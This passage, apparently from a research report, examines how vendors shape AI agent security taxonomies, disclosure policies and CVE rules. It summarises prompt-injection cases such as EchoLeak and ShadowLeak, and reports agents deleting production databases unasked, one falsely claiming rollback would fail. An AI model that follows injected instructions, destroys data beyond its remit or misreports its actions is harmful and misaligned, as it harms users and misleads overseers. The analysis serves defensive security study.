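Six of these involve an attacker or a compromised component. An agent could disclose its design to anyone who asked, but Microsoft included this failure because attackers can use what they learn.

The new categories came from a year of red-team tests on deployed agents. The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. In several tests, an attack went from an outside input to a serious outcome, such as data theft, without any human action after someone started the agent. Microsoft describes these results with phrases such as "very high frequency" but does not give the number of tests or successes in its announcement. It also says the tests disproved some of the first version's predictions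 but does not say which.

A red team will mostly find attacks. Microsoft presumably also has support requests and logs that record accidents, and a revision based on those might have added quite different categories. The other figures Microsoft cites also count security flaws, not harm. An audit of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities, and 99 CVEs were published for MCP-related software in 2025.

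Microsoft has conflicting commercial interests in the taxonomy. It sells identity and monitoring software, so it could gain from the new remedies, which include verifiable identities for agents and monitoring for unusual approval requests. The announcement doesn't recommend any of these products by name. Microsoft also develops agents and would look better with a shorter list of failures, yet it made the list longer. It calls the taxonomy "not a compliance checklist" but tells red teams that the seven new categories should be "mandatory coverage areas". A customer buying a security test could easily use those categories as a checklist.

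Microsoft used OWASP's list more directly for marketing. *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* goes through the ten entries and then presents Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, as a way to deal with them.

### Cisco's framework and its rivals

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) set out to classify "the full range of AI risks". Like ATT&CK, their framework groups attackers' methods by goal, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Additional lists cover 14 threats to MCP and 22 to the AI supply chain, and the researchers promised another for agents.

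To classify harmful content, Cisco reviewed research, datasets, standards and existing safeguards, and merged the results into 25 categories. It explains less about how it chose the attacker objectives, saying only that they cover the malicious goals seen in practice. It doesn't measure how often failures happen or how much harm they do. Its statistics come from its own survey, in which only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. That figure measures companies' confidence, and Cisco can use it to market its security products.

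Accidents are hard to classify in a scheme organized by attackers' goals. One of the 19 objectives, "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", includes hallucinations and unauthorized legal advice, although Chang and colleagues accept that these can occur without an attacker. In Lemkin's case, the Replit agent's false statement that a rollback wouldn't work could count as a hallucination. The deletion itself has no clear category. The closest is "Unsafe System / Browser / File Execution", which Chang and colleagues treat as a way for an attacker to exploit tools.

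Some labels also change within the report. Objective 5 is "System Manipulation" in a passage about the EU AI Act but "Persistence" in the full list, and objective 2 is data theft in one place and jailbreaking in another. These inconsistencies look like hurried editing, but they are a problem in a document meant to give companies a common language for reporting incidents.

Chang and colleagues compare their framework with others by rating each one's coverage of seven dimensions as yes, partial or no. The dimensions are content safety, AI security, the AI lifecycle, agents and tools, multiple kinds of media, supply chains, and "unified integration".

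| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP's AI lists | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| AI companies' own guidelines | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The Cisco researchers chose the dimensions themselves, and most of the dimensions restate their framework's design principles, so the comparison mainly shows how closely other frameworks resemble Cisco's. The researchers give no rule for what counts as "partial", and some ratings are hard to accept. NIST's taxonomy is entirely about attacks on AI but gets only a "partial" for AI security. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added 14 agent techniques two months earlier, according to regantih's *The Risks That Bite*, a chapter of an online book about agents in business.

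Comparing the frameworks on other reasonable dimensions would have changed the result. ATLAS would do well on the use of documented cases, but Chang and colleagues count its reliance on documented attacks as a limitation. Cisco's framework would do worse on matching each category to specific controls. Chang and colleagues admit that its first release doesn't fully do this, yet they criticize OWASP's lists as difficult to turn into controls. The choice of dimensions doesn't need a commercial explanation, since academics who propose a new framework also tend to compare it on the points where it is strongest.

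The framework doesn't name any Cisco products, but Cisco has a stake in several of its remedies. Model scanning and prompt injection detection resemble the remedies that Robust Intelligence recommended before Cisco bought it. Another remedy is network segmentation, and Cisco is best known for network equipment. The report twice calls its readers "customers".

However, the framework's six areas of defense cover most of what any AI security team might do, so they would overlap with any large security vendor's products. The framework is also in its first edition, so readers can't yet tell whether Cisco adds categories when it launches matching products.

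Cisco's staff also held different views of the rival lists. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy and reviewed OWASP's agent list, praised the OWASP list as "a thoroughly validated foundation" in the same month that Chang and colleagues called it too narrow for a comprehensive view.

### OWASP's ten entries, with and without attackers

Steve Wilson founded OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, which first appeared in 2023. In late 2025 he was chief product officer at the security firm Exabeam, according to OWASP (2025). OWASP began publishing documents about agents in February 2025 and released its Top 10 for agents that December. John Sotiropoulos of the IT services company Kainos, Keren Katz of Tenable and Ron Del Rosario of the business software company SAP led the agent list. The language-model list already included "excessive agency", but Sotiropoulos and colleagues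 write that agents needed deeper treatment.

The table below sorts the ten entries by whether the harm that OWASP's leaders describe needs an attacker, meaning somebody who deliberately tampers with the agent or what it reads.

| Entry | The harm in brief | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions make an assistant leak data | Yes |
| 2. Tool Misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | No |
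| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts beyond its intended scope with leaked credentials | No |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Somebody poisons a component the agent relies on | Yes |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Crafted input makes an agent run harmful code | Yes |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information changes later behavior | Yes |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Fake messages misdirect other agents | Yes |
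| 8. Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | No |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Convincing explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | No |
| 10. Rogue Agents | An agent pursues the wrong goal or hides what it is doing | No |

Five of the ten risks can happen without an attacker, though a stricter count would include only Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents. The other three are debatable. OWASP's press release presents two of these, Tool Misuse and Identity and Privilege Abuse, as ways for attackers to subvert agents. But an agent can also do both by itself, as when one found an access token and deleted a live database hosted on Railway. The third is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, for which Palo Alto Networks describes attackers who take advantage of people's trust, while OWASP's leaders mention only agents that sound convincing.

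Those two entries show that security firms write about more than attacks. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* explains that the original fault may be a hallucination, and that the entry is defined by how the fault spreads. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* gives the example of a rogue agent that deletes backups because it has concluded that this is the best way to cut costs.

But including accidents didn't work against vendors' commercial interests. PointGuard AI, a security firm, advertises "emergency kill switches" against rogue agents, and its *OWASP ASI08* recommends the same switches for cascading failures. Because vendors can sell a product for almost any entry, the presence of accidents on the list is weak evidence about whether commercial interests shaped it. It would be more revealing if the list left out failures that developers can prevent cheaply by themselves.

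Of the 137 cases in Cyera's count that did real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or destroyed code. In almost all of these, a coding agent had access to a command line or code repository and didn't have to ask for confirmation before running a destructive command. Developers can add a confirmation step without buying anything. OWASP's list has no separate entry for these deletions. An analyst could file them under Tool Misuse, ranked second, or Rogue Agents, ranked tenth, so a reader can't tell from the list how urgent they are.

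OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer taxonomy that accompanies the Top 10, shows how security specialists can describe an accidental failure as an attack. It describes threat modeling as analyzing a system from an adversary's perspective, then applies its categories to hypothetical agents. For a smart-home agent, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" means approving suspicious visitors because the agent prioritizes convenience over security. For an office assistant, the same category means that an attacker steals data through the agent while the user sees a normal email summary. For an expense-processing agent, the stated risk is that it changes its own logic to reach a goal, but the example describes an attacker exploiting processing deadlines.

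Professional habit explains this better than commercial interest does. A firm that sells protection against misbehaving agents would gain by keeping the version without an attacker, because customers would have one more thing to worry about.

OWASP (2026) also gathered AI security incidents and exploit disclosures from January to early April 2026 and matched each one to entries in its own Top 10 lists. This collection can't reveal what the lists are missing, and it is unlikely to include an accident that nobody considers a security matter. That September, OWASP tried a stricter check by comparing expert rankings for its language-model list with thousands of incidents.

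### Who writes OWASP's lists

The three taxonomies share categories such as goal hijacking and supply chain compromise, but the groups that wrote them overlap and know one another's work well. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, sat on the review board for OWASP's agent list, as did Anderson from Cisco. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier document on agent threats. The shared categories may still reflect real dangers, but the agreement is weaker evidence of this than it would be if the groups were separate.

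The companion taxonomy names 39 contributors and lists employers for most of them. The count below includes each person once, under the first employer listed, and groups employers by their main business.

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Security product vendors | 8 | Zenity (2), Apex Security AI, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Pangea, Trend Micro, Vijil |
| Security and AI consultancies | 5 | Cloudsec.ai (2), Cyber Growth, DistributedApps.ai, RockCyber |
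| Other technology companies | 15 | SAP (4), Intuit (3), IBM (2), Amazon Web Services, Aspen Technology, Kainos, Meta, Raft, Twilio |
| Companies in other industries | 4 | Bank of Montreal, Commerzbank, Hilton, Lyft |
| None given | 7 | |

Security product vendors employed eight of the contributors, or about a fifth. Counting IBM and Amazon Web Services, which sell security products among many other things, would raise the number to 11. Vendors employed three of the project's 14 leaders and core members, a similar share. No contributor listed a university or government agency as an employer, but the seven reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute.

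These figures make it unlikely that security vendors outvoted everyone else. They don't show who wrote each category, though, and a draft by only two people started the OWASP dispute of 2017. The figures are also for the companion taxonomy, and the mix may be different among the more than 100 people who contributed to the Top 10.

### Sponsors and a product directory

OWASP's language-model project began taking paid sponsors in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), and nine more joined the following April (OWASP, 2025). *Sponsorship Comittment* lists annual prices from $7,500 for a small startup to $35,000 for a large company. In return, OWASP offers benefits such as joint webinars and a logo in every document the project produces, but it says sponsorship has no effect on governance (*Become A Sponsor*). Most of the sponsors described in *Sponsors and Supporters* are security firms, including HiddenLayer,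 Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Trend Micro. One exception is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The fees are modest for companies of this size. If vendors influence the lists, it is more likely through the time their employees spend writing and reviewing them, which any company can offer without becoming a sponsor.

In March 2026, OWASP (2026) noted that larger companies had bought five of its former sponsors, including Lakera, acquired by Check Point, and Prompt Security, acquired by SentinelOne. OWASP presented the purchases as evidence of the "foundational role" its frameworks had played in shaping the AI security market. This is a surprising boast for a neutral standards project. It probably also exaggerates OWASP's importance, since large security firms had plenty of reason to buy AI startups without OWASP's lists.

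The project also runs a product directory, OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, which has 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones. Visitors can sort them by the Top 10 lists. Suppliers submit their own entries, and OWASP reviews them for accuracy and rejects any that mention competitors. OWASP says inclusion isn't an endorsement.

Such a directory helps people who have to protect an agent and don't know where to start. It also lets buyers look for products by risk category. In 2017 vendors had to connect their products to OWASP's list themselves, as Contrast Security did in its advertising, but OWASP now helps them do it. In its December 2025 press release, OWASP quotes the security firm HUMAN recommending HUMAN's own product, AgenticTrust. Fujitsu, a sponsor, says it uses OWASP's mappings to develop products that scan agents and language models.

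### A standard from one of the reviewers

The security firm Zenity has been unusually active in OWASP's work. Its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, reviewed the agent Top 10. He also co-leads OWASP's system for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities, according to Zenity, and co-created a technical standard for controlling agents that OWASP later adopted.

The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, defines points at which an agent's software must pause, such as when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or runs code. At each point, a separate program checks the proposed action against a policy and allows, blocks or changes it. These checks could stop accidents as well as attacks. They might have saved Lemkin's database if the policy had prohibited deleting anything during the code freeze.

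The May launch announcement said that no single company owned or controlled the standard. However, both coordinators it named, Bargury and Rock Lambros, worked for Zenity, and Forkast describes the standard as originally Zenity's. By September 2026 the standard's creators had donated it to the OWASP project (OWASP, 2026), which made the claim of independence more convincing.

The standard's license lets anyone copy and change it, so Zenity's rivals can use it too. One rival, Pillar Security, was a founding contributor. Its *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* explains that, without a common standard, each vendor's controls work only inside that vendor's product. Security vendors as a group therefore stand to gain from an interface that gives them access to other companies' agents. Agent developers that make their own controls may gain less, and some have competing proposals. Microsoft's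 *Agent Control Specification*, for example, describes a separate project with the same initials as the standard.

Zenity's staff have helped name agent failures, score them and design a remedy, a wider role than Contrast had in 2017. But no entry in the Top 10 is as closely tied to Zenity's products as the disputed draft category was to Contrast's, and Bargury was one of many reviewers. Zenity's role gives it an opportunity to bias the work, but no public evidence shows that it has done so.

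### The agent techniques in ATLAS

The 14 agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in October 2025 all describe attacks, but so does every other technique in the catalog, whether it came from a security vendor or someone else. The absence of accidents could therefore reflect either the vendors' influence or the catalog's format. A fairer test would check whether vendors are more likely than academics to propose attacks that match the vendors' own products.

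At least one security vendor has pointed out that the standard lists don't make room for accidents. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4*, from 2024, observed that accidental risks often come from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. Trend Micro later sponsored OWASP's AI project.

### The case for the lists and practitioners' complaints

OWASP's defenders can point out that the project publishes its contributors' names, so outsiders can count their employers. Anyone may copy or adapt the companion taxonomy, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Attacks on agents are a technical subject, and a list written without the people who study them would probably be worse. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who reviewed the Top 10, called it "technically sound".

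Competition between sponsors is a more limited safeguard. In 2017 a rival of Contrast's helped defeat a category that favored Contrast. Competing sponsors would have the same reason to object to an agent category tailored to one company's product, but much less reason to object to one that brings all of them more customers.

Some of the most specific criticism comes from rharang, a language-model security practitioner who contributed to an earlier edition of the language-model list but not to the 2025 one. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang praises the entry on prompt injection and calls the list's existence "a net good", but complains mainly that names, threats and remedies often don't match. For instance, the entry on sensitive information recommends homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. This can protect a model from an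 untrustworthy company running it, but it doesn't stop a user from extracting data by asking questions. The entry on data poisoning omits what rharang considers the most important protection, controlling who can change the training data.

The mistakes seem more typical of a document with many authors and too little editing, and several of them help no particular vendor. rharang doesn't suggest a commercial motive, though a suspicious reader might see one because the missing remedy is ordinary and the recommended one is exotic.

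In another objection, rharang writes that the content of "Misinformation", an entry about false output that needs no attacker, is fine but doesn't really belong on a list of security risks. If OWASP had followed that advice, a practitioner's idea of what security means would have led its list to cover fewer accidents.

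## 2025 to 2026: which agent failures AI developers accept as vulnerabilities

AI developers also have to decide what counts as a security problem, because outsiders keep reporting failures in their products. A company's disclosure policy lists which reports the company accepts and where researchers should send them, and many companies pay bounties for valid reports. The policy is in effect a failure taxonomy, and agent developers have a reason to keep it short, because each category they accept means more reports to check and more flaws to fix.

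### What 264 companies' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the policies of 264 AI companies from Gartner's product lists. They found no reporting channel for 96 (36%). The other 168 offered at least a contact address, but only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

The researchers broke the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them first coded the same 100 passages separately and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement). They then counted how often the policies placed each type of AI problem in or out of scope. These are some of the 140 mentions they found:

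| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

None of the 17 named types in the full list describes an agent that destroys data by mistake. A company might accept a report of such a failure under "system integrity", but a researcher couldn't count on it.

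Companies usually accept model extraction as a vulnerability and usually refuse jailbreaks, though an attacker can attempt either by sending a model ordinary queries, and neither is easy to rule out completely. This suggests that companies may be quicker to accept threats to their own property, and Piao and colleagues also think intellectual property is the likely reason for accepting extraction. But extraction causes a clear loss, whereas Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The numbers are also small, and computer security academics, who have no product to protect, concentrate on technical attacks too.

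Policies don't always match practice. Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI, but the company has fixed a flaw in its coding tool that let a prompt injection run code through the agent. Another 49 companies whose policies don't mention AI take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added OWASP's language-model categories to their forms. A researcher can therefore file a report under an OWASP category without knowing whether the company will accept it.

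Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database draws on the news, and few of these problems involve an agent taking an action, so the comparison doesn't show that companies ignore the failures that matter most.

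### What OpenAI and Google accept now

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. In March 2026 it launched a second bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). This bounty pays for attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, if they work at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. The wording doesn't require an attacker, so an accidental deletion could qualify. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for some of them.

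The safety bounty pays much less than the security bounty. Safety reports earned up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and security reports up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. A researcher motivated by money would look for security flaws first. Pricing at other companies varies. Of the 33 bounties in Piao and colleagues' sample with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for traditional flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

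Google's AI bug bounty, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model does something its developer or user didn't intend). But SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data. A prompt injection with either result would presumably qualify because of its effect, but the same changes made by an agent without an attacker probably wouldn't. Google doesn't pay for reports of the excluded problems, but encourages people to submit them through its products.

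Whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier is decided separately from whether it earns a bounty. OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can assign identifiers to flaws in its own products. Its policy, OpenAI (2025), excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behavior. The company also generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers, and it assigns them to other flaws only if they are exploitable and "important". According to Forkast, Anthropic became a CNA in July 2026, with a scope covering both its software and its services.

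Earlier in 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA called for AI companies to play a bigger part in the CVE program (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic to lead its vulnerability disclosure work. Nothing suggests the move affected the program's rules.

### Why agents fit CVE badly

The CVE system works best for software that behaves the same way every time and comes in numbered versions. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so an attack on an agent may work once and then fail. OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but less reliable attacks can still be dangerous. Suppose an attack hijacks an agent one time in ten. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has this chance of succeeding at least once:

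1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Accidents are even harder to reproduce. If an agent wrongly deleted files in one out of 10,000 tasks and customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would wrongly delete files in about 100 tasks a day. But a researcher who repeated a task 50 times would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Hosted agents cause a different problem because a developer can change them overnight without giving them a new version number, and customers have nothing to install. Customers who run a program on their own computers, by contrast, need to know which versions have a flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) partly accommodate hosted products by allowing dates in place of version numbers and providing a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. They also forbid CNAs to base the decision whether to assign a CVE number solely on a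 flaw's involving the cloud or AI.

OpenAI's reluctance to assign CVE numbers to server flaws fits poorly with the 2024 rules, which recommend a number for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers need to act. OpenAI could argue that a CVE is of little use to customers who have nothing to do, and the word "generally" in its policy does allow exceptions.

It can also be unclear whose flaw it is. For example, an office agent might use one firm's model and another firm's email tool, and the customer might have let it forward any message. A malicious email could then trick the agent into sending a contract to a stranger. Each party could reasonably blame the other two, because the model followed the wrong instructions, the tool sent what the agent asked it to send, and the customer granted too much access.

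Under the 2024 rules, when a flaw arises from a shared component that can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE. If there is no secure way to use the component, one CVE covers all the products. For the office agent, someone would have to decide whether anybody can build a secure agent on a model that sometimes treats an email's contents as its user's instructions, and experts could easily disagree.

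In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues against assigning CVEs to models. The CVE program's AI working group leaned the same way in October 2025, when it told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The group was drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. Excluding models from CVE suits companies that make them, but NVIDIA also makes frameworks, so it would still have to record flaws in some of its own products. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for building new AI vulnerability standards into CVE, which would suit a company that sells protection against those vulnerabilities.

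A supervising organization can overrule a developer that refuses to number a flaw. Under the 2024 rules, it must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability if the flaw is already public and the developer declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) add that a CNA must offer a way to request a number without terms that would interfere with publishing a record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first.

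Accidents remain outside the CVE system, even though its rules define vulnerabilities to include conditions that allow a violation of a security policy. When an agent deletes a database, the loss of availability is a security harm, but the developer can answer that the agent had permission to delete data. Researchers who study CVE records tend to divide them in similar ways. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI.

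### EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and false statements

Microsoft accepted EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, as a vulnerability, assigned it a CVE number and fixed it. The security firm Aim Security showed that an attacker's email could make Copilot send out an organization's private data without anyone clicking on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's higher rating suggests that it was not trying to play down the problem.

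The CVE catalog has one record for EchoLeak, titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" (cited in *EchoLeak*, 2025), so a search of titles for "prompt injection" would miss it. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Without one, the flaw doesn't qualify for CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, and it isn't an incident under definitions that require realized harm.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. They reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's monitoring tools might not have detected the leak. Under the CVE policy that OpenAI published that November, a server-side flaw would generally get no CVE number. Anyone who compared Microsoft and OpenAI by counting CVEs could conclude that Microsoft's agents were less secure, when Microsoft may simply have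 recorded more flaws.

Refused reports seldom appear in official records, so developers' written exclusions are often the best evidence of what they reject. Piao and colleagues do mention that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their language-processing systems. Most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

OpenAI's policy contains one of the clearest written refusals to treat a failure as a vulnerability. OpenAI called false statements "strictly out of scope" in the policy, reasoning that solving them usually takes a good deal of research. They therefore add nothing to its CVE count. But in Piao and colleagues' sample of incidents, OpenAI accounted for 26% of company mentions in misinformation cases, the largest share. ChatGPT's wide use and frequent news coverage affect that share, so it isn't a failure rate. Still, the problem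 is prominent in the incident database and doesn't show up in the CVE catalog.

### Whether a reason not to pay is a reason not to record

Among the companies that explained their exclusions, eight said the problem had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems that testers couldn't reproduce, four cited low risk, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. These are decent reasons not to pay an outsider for a report, but weaker reasons for keeping no record of what happened.

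Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For abuse risks, Google keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse. This is a sensible way to treat a useful feature, but Google can't tell whether the protections work unless it counts how often they fail.

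A flaw that can't be patched can still get a CVE. Under the 2024 rules, CNAs are to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, including those in discontinued products that will never get one. Developers have a better argument for excluding jailbreaks. Under the 2026 rules, getting around "inherently imperfect" detection or protection usually doesn't count as a vulnerability, and a model's safety training fits that description fairly well. The same rule benefits mitigation vendors, because a filter that misses a prompt injection usually isn't considered vulnerable either. The 2024 edition made an exception for products that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed, but the current edition no longer mentions it.

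Companies have good reason to fear being flooded with reports. GitHub split its bounty into public and private programs in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). At a forum in July 2026, people who handle reports complained of duplicates, false positives and unsustainable workloads (notes from the CVE Program, 2026). If companies also paid for every false statement by a chatbot, they would receive many more reports.

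A developer can record failures without paying a bounty or requesting a CVE. It could publish monthly totals by product and type of harm, with details only for serious cases. Piao and colleagues recommend something similar. They want companies to track content problems and share data with outside researchers, even if they don't accept these problems as vulnerabilities. Some companies may already keep such records privately, but the study could not check this.

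Anthropic has shown that a developer can keep a large public record when it wants to. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had disclosed to 680 open-source projects, including many with no CVE. Its models found these flaws in other people's software, so the list also advertises the models. A comparable list of its own agents' mistakes would be much worse publicity, and it would be harder to compile because the evidence is often in customers' private logs.

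## 2025 to 2026: how vendor-written categories enter official guidance

A developer's disclosure policy covers only reports about its own products. Official guidance can affect anyone who builds, buys or insures an agent, so it matters more which categories officials borrow and from whom. Some of this borrowing is easy to prove, but in other cases officials may not have borrowed anything.

Copied wording is the best evidence that official guidance drew on a vendor's list, especially when the copy repeats a mistake. A citation is nearly as good, because it shows that officials knew the list and thought it worth recommending. Someone who worked on both documents could have carried categories from one to the other, but may not have. A company's response to a public consultation shows only what the company wanted, since officials who later did something similar may have had their own reasons.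 The weakest evidence is resemblance alone, such as the overlap between Protect AI's submission to the White House and Section 1512 of the U.S. defense act.

### One author at OWASP, in Whitehall and at ETSI

The best-documented route is through John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned him to write a guide to its voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, and officials from the department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each version. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* goes through the code's 13 principles and suggests how four kinds of project could meet them, from a shop's chatbot to a company training its own language model. The credit line names his employer at the time, Kainos, but not his role at OWASP.

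ETSI, a European standards organization, published its own version, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, in May 2025. It is also organized around 13 principles and opens with the same sentence as the British guide. In both, the growing deployment and technological advancements of AI "has further reiterated the need" for tailored security requirements, with the same grammatical error of "has" for "have". The British guide had announced that ETSI would receive and use its text.

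In *Agentic Security* (2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, Sotiropoulos describes his guide as now part of ETSI's baseline standard for AI security. This is a slight overstatement, because the guide became a technical report full of examples, while the requirements are in a separate specification. According to ETSI, the committee behind that specification included representatives of international organizations and government bodies as well as cybersecurity experts, so Sotiropoulos was far from the only influence on it. ETSI later issued a European Standard on the same subject, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

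### What the guide took from OWASP

Sotiropoulos lists common threats near the start of the guide. Comparing that list with OWASP's 2025 list for language models and a 2019 list by Microsoft and Harvard researchers shows which categories probably came from OWASP.

| Threat in the British guide | OWASP's 2025 language-model list | Microsoft's 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Poisoning attack |
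| Supply chain attacks | Supply Chain | Supply chain attacks |
| Evasion | No entry | Perturbation attack |
| Model extraction | No entry | Model stealing |
| Disclosure of personal or confidential information | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Partly covered by model inversion |
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | No entry |
| Excessive agency | Excessive Agency | No entry |
| Model denial of service | Closest match: Unbounded Consumption | No entry |

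Most of these terms were already in common use when he wrote. Prompt injection is missing from the 2019 list because it is a newer idea, and NIST's taxonomy also covers it. "Excessive agency" is the clearest borrowing from OWASP. The guide defines it as a system's ability to make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope, which could lead to "unintended consequences or misuse". Lemkin's coding agent, which could delete a live database during a code freeze, is a fair example of how this can happen without an attacker.

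The OWASP category that British guidance most clearly adopted covers accidents, and the obvious remedy, giving the agent fewer permissions, doesn't require a new product. This fits poorly with the theory that vendors' lists push official attention toward attacks. The guide as a whole still leans toward attacks, since it aims to protect people from vulnerabilities that could result in "attacks" on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

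It also refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and the OWASP AI Exchange (another OWASP collection of AI threats), which it calls "complete taxonomies". That description doesn't fit ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, because both deliberately leave out failures without an adversary, such as an agent wiping a database by mistake.

Other citations are closer to instructions. In the chatbot example, staff training should cover at least the OWASP Top 10 for language models, as well as guidelines from the NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator. Sotiropoulos suggests that smaller organizations can keep their training current by discussing important developments, such as a new edition of the OWASP list, in meetings. When OWASP's volunteers revise the list, they therefore change what some British companies teach their staff, and no official has to approve the change.

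He had helped lead the lists he was recommending, which is a mild conflict of interest. OWASP gives the lists away, and much of the guide's advice would not help a vendor sell products. It advises companies planning a chatbot to check whether a simpler algorithm would do the job. It suggests code reviews and mentoring as training for small firms, and it recommends free newsletters and public chat channels, including OWASP's. The guide also cites official sources throughout, including CISA and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency.

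A more serious problem is that the official bodies and OWASP were checking each other's work. NCSC officials reviewed the British guide, and Sotiropoulos lists the NCSC and NIST among those consulted on OWASP's Top 10 for agents. NIST's Apostol Vassilev, lead author of its attack taxonomy, was on that list's review board. Sotiropoulos also represented OWASP in a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. This probably improved all the documents, but when an official document and an OWASP list agree, a reader can't treat them as independent sources.

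### NIST asks about three types of failure

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login systems, and concentrates on risks that come from the machine learning model inside the agent. It names three:

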